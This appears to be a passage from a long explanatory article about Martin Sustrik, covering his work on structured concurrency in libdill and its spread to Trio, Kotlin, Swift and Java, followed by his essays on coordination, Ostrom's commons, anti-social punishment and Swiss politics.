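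Ordinary function calls already obey this rule. When `main` calls `foo` and `foo` calls `bar`, the computer puts a record of each call on top of the previous one, forming the call stack. It removes the records in reverse order, so `bar` always returns before `foo`. With concurrency, `foo` can have several functions running at once, and the stack branches into a tree. If every child ends before its parent, one can still trace any running function back to `main`. In *Structured Concurrency Kickoff*, a post on the Trio forum, Sustrik recommends this picture to language implementers, because they would never remove a function's record while the functions it had called were still running.

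He also had a practical reason. Each coroutine needs memory for its own stack, and libdill lets the programmer place that memory inside the parent's stack. If the parent returned first, leaving the coroutine orphaned, the next function call could reuse the same memory and the two would overwrite each other's data.

### From libmill to libdill

Sustrik's earlier library, libmill, copied Go's concurrency into C. According to the libdill documentation, libmill was meant to contain no innovations or experiments. Sustrik then declared libmill finished, to be maintained but not changed. He had argued in 2015 that software projects should end this way. He kept the experiments for libdill, which he began in January 2016.

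The main experiment was cancellation, which means stopping a task before it finishes. The post *Getting rid of state machines (II)*, from 25 January 2016, shows why this mattered to him. A program counts messages from two sources, A and B. Then A starts sending each message in two parts, a header and a body. While the program waits for the body, it can't count messages from B. The programmer can add a flag that records whether a header has arrived, but that is a small state machine, and it grows with every complication. (Sustrik's sample code for this version, which he admits he never compiled, still waits for the body.) The cleaner solution is a separate goroutine that joins headers to bodies and passes on whole messages.

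This doesn't work for cancellation. Suppose B is now the signal to stop. If a separate goroutine waits for B, the counter never receives it and never stops. If the counter waits for B as well, it again has to handle two kinds of event at once.

Sustrik therefore proposed that a language with efficient lightweight threads and built-in cancellation would let programmers break up every program into simple functions without state machines. He called this an intuition and invited counterexamples. The cancellation mechanism would have to be very general. It had to stop a whole program or one part of it, with a timeout if needed, without leaking memory or other resources. It had to allow a grace period for unfinished work and skip it when no work remained. It also had to work when a larger part of the program was cancelled while a smaller part inside it was already shutting down. Sustrik had tried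 to design this mechanism for several years and failed repeatedly, but now thought he had a solution.

On 7 February he published the post "Structured Concurrency". As quoted in rednafi's *Structured concurrency & Go*, it defines the term to mean that a lightweight thread may not outlive the thread that launched it. According to the reading notes in baekjungho's *Structured Concurrency*, the post also says that cancellation is manageable because lightweight threads take turns voluntarily. Their code therefore already consists of short chunks, and a program never has to stop a thread at a random point.

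In Go, the `go` statement returns no handle to the coroutine it starts. In libdill it does, and closing the handle cancels the coroutine. Any call in the coroutine that would have to wait, for example for a timer or a message, then fails with an error code. The coroutine can't do much without such calls, so it soon ends, but it has time to release its memory first. The parent waits until it has ended. Returning error codes is the style of error handling Sustrik had defended in his posts against C++.

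Other changes from libmill were smaller. Closing a channel, the link through which coroutines exchange messages, now alerted both senders and receivers, so a receiver could tell several senders that it was stopping. Errors that had crashed the program, as they would in Go, now produced return codes. Sustrik also split the function that waits for a network connection into two, one for each direction, because he thought data flowing both ways called for two coroutines.

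All of this depends on the programmer's discipline. The compiler doesn't check that the programmer closes each handle, and according to the libdill website, "you have to do it by hand". A coroutine that ignores the error code can keep its parent waiting forever, and one that never makes a waiting call can hold the processor indefinitely.

### Speed, on one core

According to the release notes in libdill's *Past versions*, version 0.9-beta (19 November 2016) could switch between coroutines in as little as 6 nanoseconds (billionths of a second), create a coroutine in 26, and pass a message through a channel in 40. These are the project's own best results, from an unspecified machine in 2016. They support Sustrik's claim that coroutines can have little enough overhead to use almost as freely as an `if` or a loop.

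All libdill coroutines in a program run on a single processor core. Switching between them therefore needs no coordination between cores, which is one reason it takes little computing time. Running on a single core is also libdill's main limitation, because to use more cores, a programmer has to start more threads or processes, each with its own coroutines.

Sustrik saw no reason in principle why structured concurrency should be limited to one core. He once wrote a version of `go` that launched an operating system process and supported cancellation, and was surprised that it worked. He deleted it. He never tried the same with operating system threads, because he found the standard C thread library too complex and fragile to build on. libdill was a hobby project, so he left this work to people with more time.

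### The bundle example

Smith's essay persuaded Sustrik to think about languages more convenient than C. He had avoided what he called "grand high-level concepts" until the low-level details were settled. In a 250bpm post on 28 April 2018, he shared some "raw" thoughts about how a language might support structured concurrency directly.

The post builds on the bundle, a group of coroutines that share one handle. A bundle lets the programmer manage similar coroutines together, such as those a server might run for each of its connections. Sustrik had added bundles to libdill that February, and Trio has a similar construct called the nursery. He disliked both names and suggested "rope", but that name was already taken.

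In Sustrik's example, the programmer creates an "any" bundle, which ends as soon as one of its members ends. Its three members are a task, a timer that sleeps for 10 seconds, and a coroutine that waits for the user to press Ctrl+C, the usual way to interrupt a program.

| What happens first | What the bundle cancels |
|---|---|
| The task finishes | The timer and the wait for Ctrl+C |
| 10 seconds pass | The task and the wait for Ctrl+C |
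| The user presses Ctrl+C | The task and the timer |

Timeouts and interruptions usually need their own mechanisms, each of which has to work with whatever the task is doing. In Sustrik's example they are two more coroutines, and the task contains no code for either. A program will usually need to respond differently to a result and a timeout, but Sustrik doesn't show how it would detect which coroutine ended first. He was also sketching a possible language; in libdill, the programmer closes bundles by hand.

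Sustrik later pointed out that bundles also save time. Suppose a server has 1,000 open connections and allows each one a second to close cleanly. If an attacker has made them all unresponsive, canceling them one at a time takes 1,000 seconds, or nearly 17 minutes, while canceling them in parallel takes one second.

Parallel cancellation isn't always right, though. If the same bundle contains a coroutine that writes the log, that coroutine may stop first and lose log messages from the connections as they shut down. To avoid this, the programmer has to put the connections in an inner bundle and the logger in an outer one.

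### What the 2018 post left open

Sustrik was unsure how a programmer should choose between ways of ending a bundle. Waiting for any member or for all members is part of what the program is meant to do, so he wanted the programmer to state it at the start. But a program usually cancels everything because of an error, which nobody can predict when creating the bundle. He suspected that these kinds of ending needed different syntax.

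Grace periods were another difficulty. If a server should wait for all its workers to finish, but for no more than 10 seconds, the programmer has to put the "all" bundle of workers inside an "any" bundle with a timer. Sustrik could imagine three or four such layers. From March 2018, libdill had a simpler solution, a function that waits for a bundle until a deadline, after which the parent cancels any workers still running. But a worker in an endless loop won't finish within any grace period unless the parent first signals it to stop, for example by closing a channel that all the workers check.

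He also didn't know whether the code that creates a bundle should belong to it. If it does, a timer in an "any" bundle can cancel that code between one line and the next. The alternative is to make that code wait while the bundle runs. Sustrik found this "kind of neat", but in his sketch the caller decides whether to wait for all the tasks or any of them. He thought that decision belonged inside the function that starts the tasks.

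Sustrik made an exception for tasks that should outlive the function that started them. His example is a network connection object containing a coroutine that regularly sends a small message to keep the connection open. One part of the program may create the connection and hand it to another, and the messages should continue after the first part has finished.

He compares coroutines to variables. Most variables disappear when their function returns, but a programmer can put one in a separate area of memory, the heap, where it stays until the program frees it. A coroutine could likewise belong to an object on the heap and end when the program frees that object. In Trio, a function can instead receive a nursery from its caller and start a task there, and the task may then outlive the function but not the nursery. Trio's solution seems safer, because the task stays in the tree and a reader can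 see from the call that the function may leave a task running. Under Sustrik's, a coroutine keeps running if the program never frees its object.

### Who deserves the credit

Sustrik has a strong claim to having named structured concurrency. The Trio forum's introduction, *About the Structured concurrency category*, says he appears to have invented the term. The blog post *Handling user input with structured concurrency* says people had used the phrase loosely for various things over the years, but attributes its current meaning to Sustrik.

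The Trio forum describes structured concurrency as having evolved "semi-independently" in several projects, including libdill, Trio, Kotlin and a Go package for groups of tasks. In a footnote to his essay, Smith lists sources he planned to review. They include Sustrik's article and libdill, but also Erlang's supervisors, scoped threads in Rust, and the parallel operator of Occam, a 1980s language. So Smith knew of Sustrik's work when he wrote the essay, but the footnote doesn't show how much of Trio's design came from it.

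Smith also went further than Sustrik in two ways. Trio enforces the rule, because a programmer cannot start a task without a nursery to put it in, and the nursery doesn't close until every task inside has ended. It also prevents lost errors. When one task fails, Trio cancels the others in its nursery, waits for them to clean up, and passes the error to the parent. As evidence that this helps, Smith describes a program that speeds up new network connections by racing several attempts. The best version for Twisted, an older Python framework, took almost 600 lines, and his was more than 15 times shorter. This is a single example chosen by Smith, Trio's own author, who was careful not to call it typical.

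Howard (2019), a programmer who expected structured concurrency to be the next big change in programming, recalls that people took notice of it only after Smith's essay. Sustrik himself called the essay "more eloquent than anything I have ever written on the topic" and told readers with time for only one article to read Smith's.

### FOSDEM and the spread to other languages

In February 2019, Sustrik gave a 15-minute talk, *Structured Concurrency*, at FOSDEM, an annual free software conference in Brussels. The abstract argues that concurrent code still looks like the tangled programs of the `goto` era, and that Go solved only part of the problem. Sustrik took his examples from Trio and libdill.

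A few days later, Yazıcı (2019) complained on the mailing list of Project Loom, which was developing lightweight threads for Java, that none of its developers had attended, although they referred to Sustrik in their own presentations. Sustrik (2019) replied the same day that he hadn't known people in Java circles were discussing structured concurrency. He listed versions in C, Python, Kotlin and Swift, and suggested a mailing list to connect the people working on it in different languages. The last release in libdill's version history came out later that month.

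Structured concurrency first came to Swift through a separate library, Venice, and was later built into the language. *What is structured concurrency?* explains that in Swift's version, a child task can't outlive its parent, and cancelling the parent automatically cancels its children. Kotlin added structured concurrency to its coroutine library in 2018. The programmer Armin Ronacher wrote in 2025 that it was the most important innovation to come out of Python's work on asynchronous code.

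Java has taken the longest. An early Project Loom page on the OpenJDK wiki recommends two articles on the subject, Smith's and Sustrik's. The first trial version let programmers choose, when they created a group of tasks, whether to stop the group when one task failed or when one succeeded. These options resemble Sustrik's "all" and "any", and the programmer chooses in advance, as he wanted. But in the example of a race between tasks, the deadline is a separate setting, while in Sustrik's bundle it is another member of the group.

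Java's developers then put the feature through seven previews, in which programmers have to switch it on and its design can still change. The seventh was in JDK 27, a version of Java's development kit that InfoQ (2026) listed for release on 15 September 2026. In October, Owen (2026) reported in *What final structured concurrency in JDK 28 means* that the developers had made the feature permanent in JDK 28, with no changes since the seventh preview. JDK 28 is due in March 2027, eleven years after Sustrik's post.

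## How did a programmer's blog come to treat coordination and institutions?

On 28 April 2018, Sustrik published a post on 250bpm with his rough thoughts about bundles of coroutines. By 30 April, he also had a post on LessWrong about people who hid Jews during the Second World War. He kept programming and writing technical posts as he wrote more essays on society.

### From network protocols to social questions

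Sustrik's blog, 250bpm, was running by 10 November 2011, when the Hacker News thread *ØMQ* (nephics, 2011) linked to its post "ØMQ: Mission Accomplished". The dispute over version 3.1 broke out the next month. For some years Sustrik wrote mainly for other programmers. *Bus Messaging Pattern* (Sústrik, 2013), a typical post, describes how to join two groups of programs into a single bus without sending messages back to the group they came from. He asked readers to help find the protocol's deficiencies.

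Sustrik's November 2015 post about Hintjens was already partly social theory. In it he asked why members of an open-source community can't declare their work finished. By spring 2018 he was writing about subjects unrelated to software. In *Research*, Sustrik (2018) asked what set the wartime rescuers apart and whether there could be more people like them. He used the records of Yad Vashem, the Israeli Holocaust memorial, which had honoured about 26,000 rescuers. They had no profession or class in common, and most had not set out to save anybody. Someone, often a near stranger, had asked them for help, and they had minutes or seconds to decide.

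Sustrik saw this as the bystander effect, people's tendency not to step in when others could. He suggested in *Research* that making it easier for a person in danger to make a credible personal plea might produce more rescuers without deep changes to society. He warned that the records were "hopelessly biased". They contain only people who said yes, so they can't show how often such a plea worked. Here, as in his essays on institutions, he was looking for a change in people's situation that would change what they did.

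### Yudkowsky's problem and Ostrom's cases

Sustrik's interest in coordination problems owes much to *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer on AI and reasoning who founded LessWrong. The book is about systems that stay bad although many of the people in them would like something better. Game theorists call a situation a Nash equilibrium if nobody can do better by changing only their own behaviour, and the equilibrium is suboptimal if everyone could do better by changing together. One of Yudkowsky's examples is hospitals that kept using an inferior treatment for babies with short bowel syndrome.

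Sustrik reviewed the book and thought it explained bad equilibria very well but offered no way out of them. As he read it, Yudkowsky's advice to a parent was to recognise that the medical system had failed and buy the medicine abroad, which might save one child but would leave the system unchanged. Sustrik sketched some remedies of his own in the review, but later dismissed them as "just me trying to be clever" and went looking for evidence of how people had escaped bad equilibria in practice.

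He found it in *Governing the Commons* (1990) by Elinor Ostrom, who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics. Ostrom studied common-pool resources, which are hard to keep people from using and which heavy use can deplete. An ocean fishery is one. A private fish farm isn't, because its owner can keep others out, and neither is a weather forecast, because listeners don't use it up. Sustrik's essay on Ostrom, *Inadequate Equilibria vs. Governance of the Commons*, appeared on LessWrong on 25 May 2018, according to the dates on the site's *Mechanism Design* page, an index of posts about designing incentives.

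Sustrik writes that people who hear about an overgrazed pasture tend to want either to divide it into private plots or to hand it to the state. Private plots don't work for a fishery, because the fish one owner spares will swim into another's net. They can also make a pasture less useful. If different parts are dry or flooded in different years, each herder's cows starve in one year and leave grass uneaten in the next.

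Ostrom's argument against relying on the state, as Sustrik describes it, is that the state makes mistakes. He gives no figures, but a small example shows the problem. Suppose a herder gains 1 unit by overgrazing, and the fine is 2. With perfect enforcement, nobody overgrazes. Now suppose inspectors catch 70% of offenders and wrongly fine 30% of the innocent. An offender can expect to pay 1.4 units and an innocent herder 0.6. Overgrazing therefore adds only 0.8 to the expected fine, less than the 1 unit it brings in, so the herders go back to ruining the pasture. A higher fine would restore the incentive in this example, but innocent herders would also pay more.

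Sustrik concludes that no policy is universally correct, because too many local details matter. Fishermen in the Sri Lankan village of Mawelle launch their nets from two sites about a kilometre and a half apart, and the rules vary by site and time of day. Economists' models don't include details such as the sea currents off one village. Sustrik compares institutions that developed locally to free markets as Friedrich Hayek described them, in which prices combine scraps of knowledge that no central planner could collect.

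Some of the rules he picks out are ingenious. In the *zanjera* irrigation systems of the Philippines, officials receive land at the tail end of the canal, so they are the first to run short if they manage the water badly. Many long-lived systems also impose surprisingly small fines. Sustrik thought a small fine might increase trust, because a farmer who is caught breaking a rule learns, without losing much money, that the monitoring works and that other people are therefore probably obeying too. He also saw that a fine might encourage people to break the rule. In a study by Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini, parents collected their children late from day care more often once they were fined for it.

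### The price of an institution

Most of these systems are centuries old, and few records survive of how people created them. So Sustrik turned to Ostrom's account of the natural water reservoirs under Los Angeles, where users made new rules in the 1940s, 1950s and 1960s. Rain refilled the reservoirs at a steady rate, and many cities and companies pumped from them. If the level fell too far, seawater would seep in and eventually ruin them. The law made things worse by basing each user's entitlement on how much it had been pumping, so lawyers advised their clients to pump as much as they could.

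In Raymond Basin, attempts at a voluntary settlement failed, and the city of Pasadena sued the city of Alhambra and 30 other producers. The case revealed that pumping exceeded replenishment by 38%, so users would have to cut pumping by more than a quarter. The law was so complicated that nobody could tell whose share a judge would cut most. Since anyone might lose the most, everyone had a reason to negotiate. Within six months they drafted an agreement to share the cuts in proportion, and all but 2 of the 32 parties signed it. The judge based his ruling on the agreement.

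West Basin was harder. The case had almost 500 parties, who were pumping three times the replenishment rate and faced cuts of two thirds. They needed two years and the threat of a court decision just to agree to return to 1949 pumping levels. A proposed judgment reached the court in 1961, after 16 years. Central Basin was larger still, but its users had watched West Basin and knew from the start that they wanted a negotiated settlement. Their process cost an estimated $450,000.

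Sustrik concluded that people can treat creating an institution as an infrastructure project with a budget, much like building a dam. He contrasted this with an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander that names coordination failure after the ancient god Moloch. Sustrik joked that reading Alexander would make you think you needed an exorcist, whereas after reading Ostrom the problem looked more like a job for "a couple of lawyers and an accountant".

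The comparison is useful, but $450,000 is only the cost of reaching the agreement and leaves out what users lost by pumping less. Keeping the cost that low also depended on courts that people obeyed and on lessons from West Basin's 16 years. Someone who pays for a dam can be fairly sure of getting one, whereas people in San Bernardino County tried to apply the West Basin model and failed. Ostrom's reasons include the county's much greater size and the possibility that it contained several separate basins. Sustrik suspected that the real cause was that the county lacked the kind of forums where West Basin's users had argued things out. He wrote that perhaps the same rules succeed or fail depending on how people arrive at them, because people learn by arguing what everyone else knows and will accept. He wanted to see an experiment on this. San Bernardino can't settle the question, since it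 differed from West Basin in size and geology as well as in procedure.

Sustrik also asked whether people could do this in places without California's courts and low corruption. His best example is the Gal Oya irrigation project in Sri Lanka, where upstream farmers were mostly Sinhalese and downstream farmers mostly Tamil. Nobody had maintained the channels along the boundary for years, and farmers spoke of murders over water. The project sent in organisers, mostly graduates from farming families, with six weeks of training. They helped the farmers on each canal plan their own work and dealt with irrigation officials for them, but imposed no policy. Within a few months, Sinhalese and Tamil farmers were clearing channels together. Because the organisers came from outside, Gal Oya shows that outsiders can start local cooperation, but not that it will start by itself.

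### How LessWrong received the Ostrom essay

LessWrong's moderators added the essay to their curated list when it was already quite old. When the forum reviewed its posts from 2018, Sustrik defended the essay. He wrote that Alexander's and Yudkowsky's writings were good introductions but left out how complex real cases are, so readers despaired of escaping a bad equilibrium. He saw the complexity as grounds for hope, because somebody who steps back may find other interests and pressures to work with. He also still liked the idea of a price tag. He thought paying to solve a coordination failure might often be the best use of money for effective altruists, who try to do the most good with a given sum.

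Another reviewer valued the case studies but doubted the contrast between "organic" institutions and imposed ones. All institutions grew somehow, the reviewer pointed out, and it would be more useful to ask how democratic one is, whether it covers the right area, and whether the people running it have something to lose. The objection is fair, since the Los Angeles agreements, Sustrik's main example, began with a lawsuit and ended with a judge's ruling. In his account, they differ from San Bernardino in who took part in the negotiations, which the word "organic" describes only vaguely.

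The same reviewer noted that all the cases were fairly small. Plots at the end of a canal may keep irrigation officials honest, but there is no obvious equivalent for global warming or an arms race. Sustrik gave a partial answer in his comments on the essay. He agreed that these systems work when they aren't too big or volatile and people know each other. Ostrom scales them up by nesting them, so that the farmers on one canal form a closed group and deal with other canals as a group. That could plausibly extend cooperation from a village to a valley, but states in an arms race have no court like Pasadena's to threaten each other with.

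### Why would anyone punish a cooperator?

People in Ostrom's cases punish those who take too much. In *Anti-social Punishment*, posted on LessWrong on 27 September 2018, Sustrik asks why some people instead punish those who contribute. He begins with a stereotype popular among Slovak intellectuals, in which the typical villager sits in the pub drinking borovička, a juniper spirit, complains about everything, does nothing to improve it, and gets in the way of anyone who tries. Sustrik had always thought the last part silly, because he saw no reason for villagers to stop someone from improving their lives for free.

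An experiment by Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Simon Gächter changed his mind. Four anonymous players each receive 20 tokens and decide how many to put into a common pool. Every player then receives 40% of the pool, whatever they contributed. A token in the pool therefore returns 1.6 tokens to the group but only 0.4 to the player who gave it. If each player gives either everything or nothing, a round ends like this:

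| Players who give everything | Each of them earns | Each free rider earns |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | – |
| 3 | 24 | 44 |
| 2 | 16 | 36 |
| 1 | 8 | 28 |
| 0 | – | 20 |

The same four people played ten rounds. In another version, players learned after each round how much the others had given and could pay to punish them. Each token spent on punishment took three from its target, and the punisher stayed anonymous. The researchers ran the game with university students in 16 cities, from Boston and Copenhagen to Chengdu and Riyadh.

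Contributions fell everywhere without punishment and rose in most cities with it, as free riders learned that free riding didn't pay. But in Minsk, Samara, Dnipropetrovsk, Muscat, Istanbul, Riyadh and Athens, contributions stayed roughly level even with punishment. Players there punished free riders about as much as players elsewhere, but they also punished people who had contributed, which cancelled the benefit. The researchers called this anti-social punishment. It was almost absent in the Western cities, and harsher in countries with a weak rule of law and weak norms of civic cooperation, as measured by attitudes to things like tax evasion and fare dodging.

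Sustrik wrote that the option to punish "had no effect" in the seven cities. A reader corrected him, pointing out that level contributions are better than falling ones. Another reader took rough figures from the paper's charts and found that among these seven cities, average contributions closely followed first-round contributions and had almost no relation to the level of anti-social punishment. Seven points read off a chart are weak evidence, but if the pattern is real, anti-social punishment may help explain why a group stays where it started, though not why one group starts lower than another.

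Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter thought the motive might be revenge. Players who had lost tokens for free riding couldn't identify their punishers, so they retaliated against the most likely suspects, the cooperators. Sustrik accepted this as part of the answer and added a story from Caracas, where he once carried an empty coffee cup around for hours, found no bin, and finally threw it on one of the heaps of rubbish along the walls. If anyone had told him off, he would have been furious, since everyone littered and he had at least tried.

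He thinks communism put whole populations in this position. The state took over every common cause, and whatever people contributed vanished into the bureaucracy. People used to say that anyone who didn't steal from common property was stealing from their own family, yet stealing from the state could get them ten years in prison. Reporting a thief therefore seemed deeply unjust, and neighbours shunned anyone who did it. Sustrik lists five Slovak insults for an informer.

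As one reader objected, this explains hostility to people who punish better than hostility to people who merely contribute. A reader from Eastern Europe, who admitted to disliking activists, suggested that people are also hostile to contributors because, if contributors make cooperation normal, everyone else will have to cooperate too. Sustrik later wrote that he was "not entirely happy" with his explanation, which rested on introspection, not game theory, and that he knew of no attempt to replicate the experiment. He also suggested that poor people may resent a moral standard the rich can easily meet. That may happen in life, but it can't easily account for this experiment, in which all the players were students and began with the same 20 tokens. Slovakia wasn't among the countries tested, and Sustrik only assumed that it would resemble Ukraine, Russia and Belarus.

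### Institutions that die on schedule, and Switzerland

On 26 June 2020, Sustrik posted *Institutional Senescence*, a short essay built on what he calls a toy model. In the model, a new institution solves its problems as they arise, until one turns out to be a suboptimal Nash equilibrium, which nobody can fix alone. The problem is too small to justify scrapping the institution, so the problem remains, and others accumulate. Some cause further problems. For example, if the rules make a treatment unavailable, patients start bribing doctors, and the country has corruption as well as poor medical care. Eventually the institution barely works, and people replace it through civil war or revolution.

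Sustrik's main suggestion is to dismantle and rebuild institutions on a schedule, before that happens. Ancient rulers did something similar when they cancelled all debts in jubilee years. Elections do it to governments, although the civil servants stay and carry over some of the bad equilibria. Removing them too would throw away what they know. His last example is the IETF working group, which "exists for, say, four months, and then dies", though the one for the encryption protocol TLS dates from 1996. Sustrik was "not at all sure" that planned death was a general solution. One reader asked why a new institution could solve a problem that the old one couldn't, and the toy model contains no answer.

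That summer Sustrik also published *Swiss Political System*, a long series. He suggests that the country's most striking feature may be its ability to avoid political polarisation, rather than its famous referendums. He notes that much of the system is informal, so people learn it by watching or asking locals. LessWrong included the first part in its collection *Coordination & Constraint*. Ammann, a Swiss reader who had studied political science, found the account accurate. Another reader enjoyed it but pointed out that Switzerland is a single country, so nobody can tell which of its many peculiarities keeps polarisation down.

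Sustrik's own answer gives bargaining a large role. In a comment in *All of Martin Sustrik's Comments + Replies*, he describes campaigners who demand a drastic change, then offer to withdraw the demand if the government passes a milder one. The referendum is a credible threat, like the lawsuit in Raymond Basin. He proposed treating every successful referendum as a system failure and publishing a postmortem on why negotiation hadn't settled the matter earlier. Engineers write similar postmortems after a server breaks down, though he doesn't draw the comparison himself.

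### Recent essays

Sustrik still writes about institutions, but his subjects have become less hopeful. In *Life at the Frontlines of Demographic Collapse*, from 2026, he describes the Japanese city of Yubari, which had about 110,000 people in 1960 and now has fewer than 7,000. The city built a coal-themed amusement park and a ski resort to attract people, and went bankrupt in 2007. As a city shrinks, its water pipes also become too wide, so water stands in them, the chlorine disappears and bacteria grow. Sustrik thinks such places should stop trying to grow and move the remaining residents closer together, but few politicians can win votes by promising to abandon a neighbourhood.

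He also faces the objection about scale that readers had made to his Ostrom essay. Shared houses for old people work for dozens or perhaps hundreds of people, he writes, but ageing countries need something that works for millions. One reader complained that the essay moves from statistics to anecdote without giving enough sources.

Sustrik has published only brief remarks on AI. He objected to defining the "singularity" as the point when AI exceeds human intelligence, arguing that there is no generic human intelligence to exceed. He isn't a native English speaker and finds AI useful for making his prose sound English. But he says he has to examine and often rewrite every sentence, so an article takes perhaps twice the effort.

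Sustrik doesn't mention ZeroMQ or the dispute with Hintjens in his essays on Ostrom, anti-social punishment or institutional senescence. But he had already held up the IETF's short-lived working groups as a model in 2015, when he was explaining that dispute. A reader may also compare Ostrom's water users with the companies that would not cede control to each other's message brokers. Sustrik does refer to open source more generally in a recent comment, where he argues that people often want to do useful work, even unpaid, and that rules stop them. When personal computers arrived in the 1980s, he says, the rule-makers hadn't yet noticed the new field, and volunteers built its software infrastructure for free.
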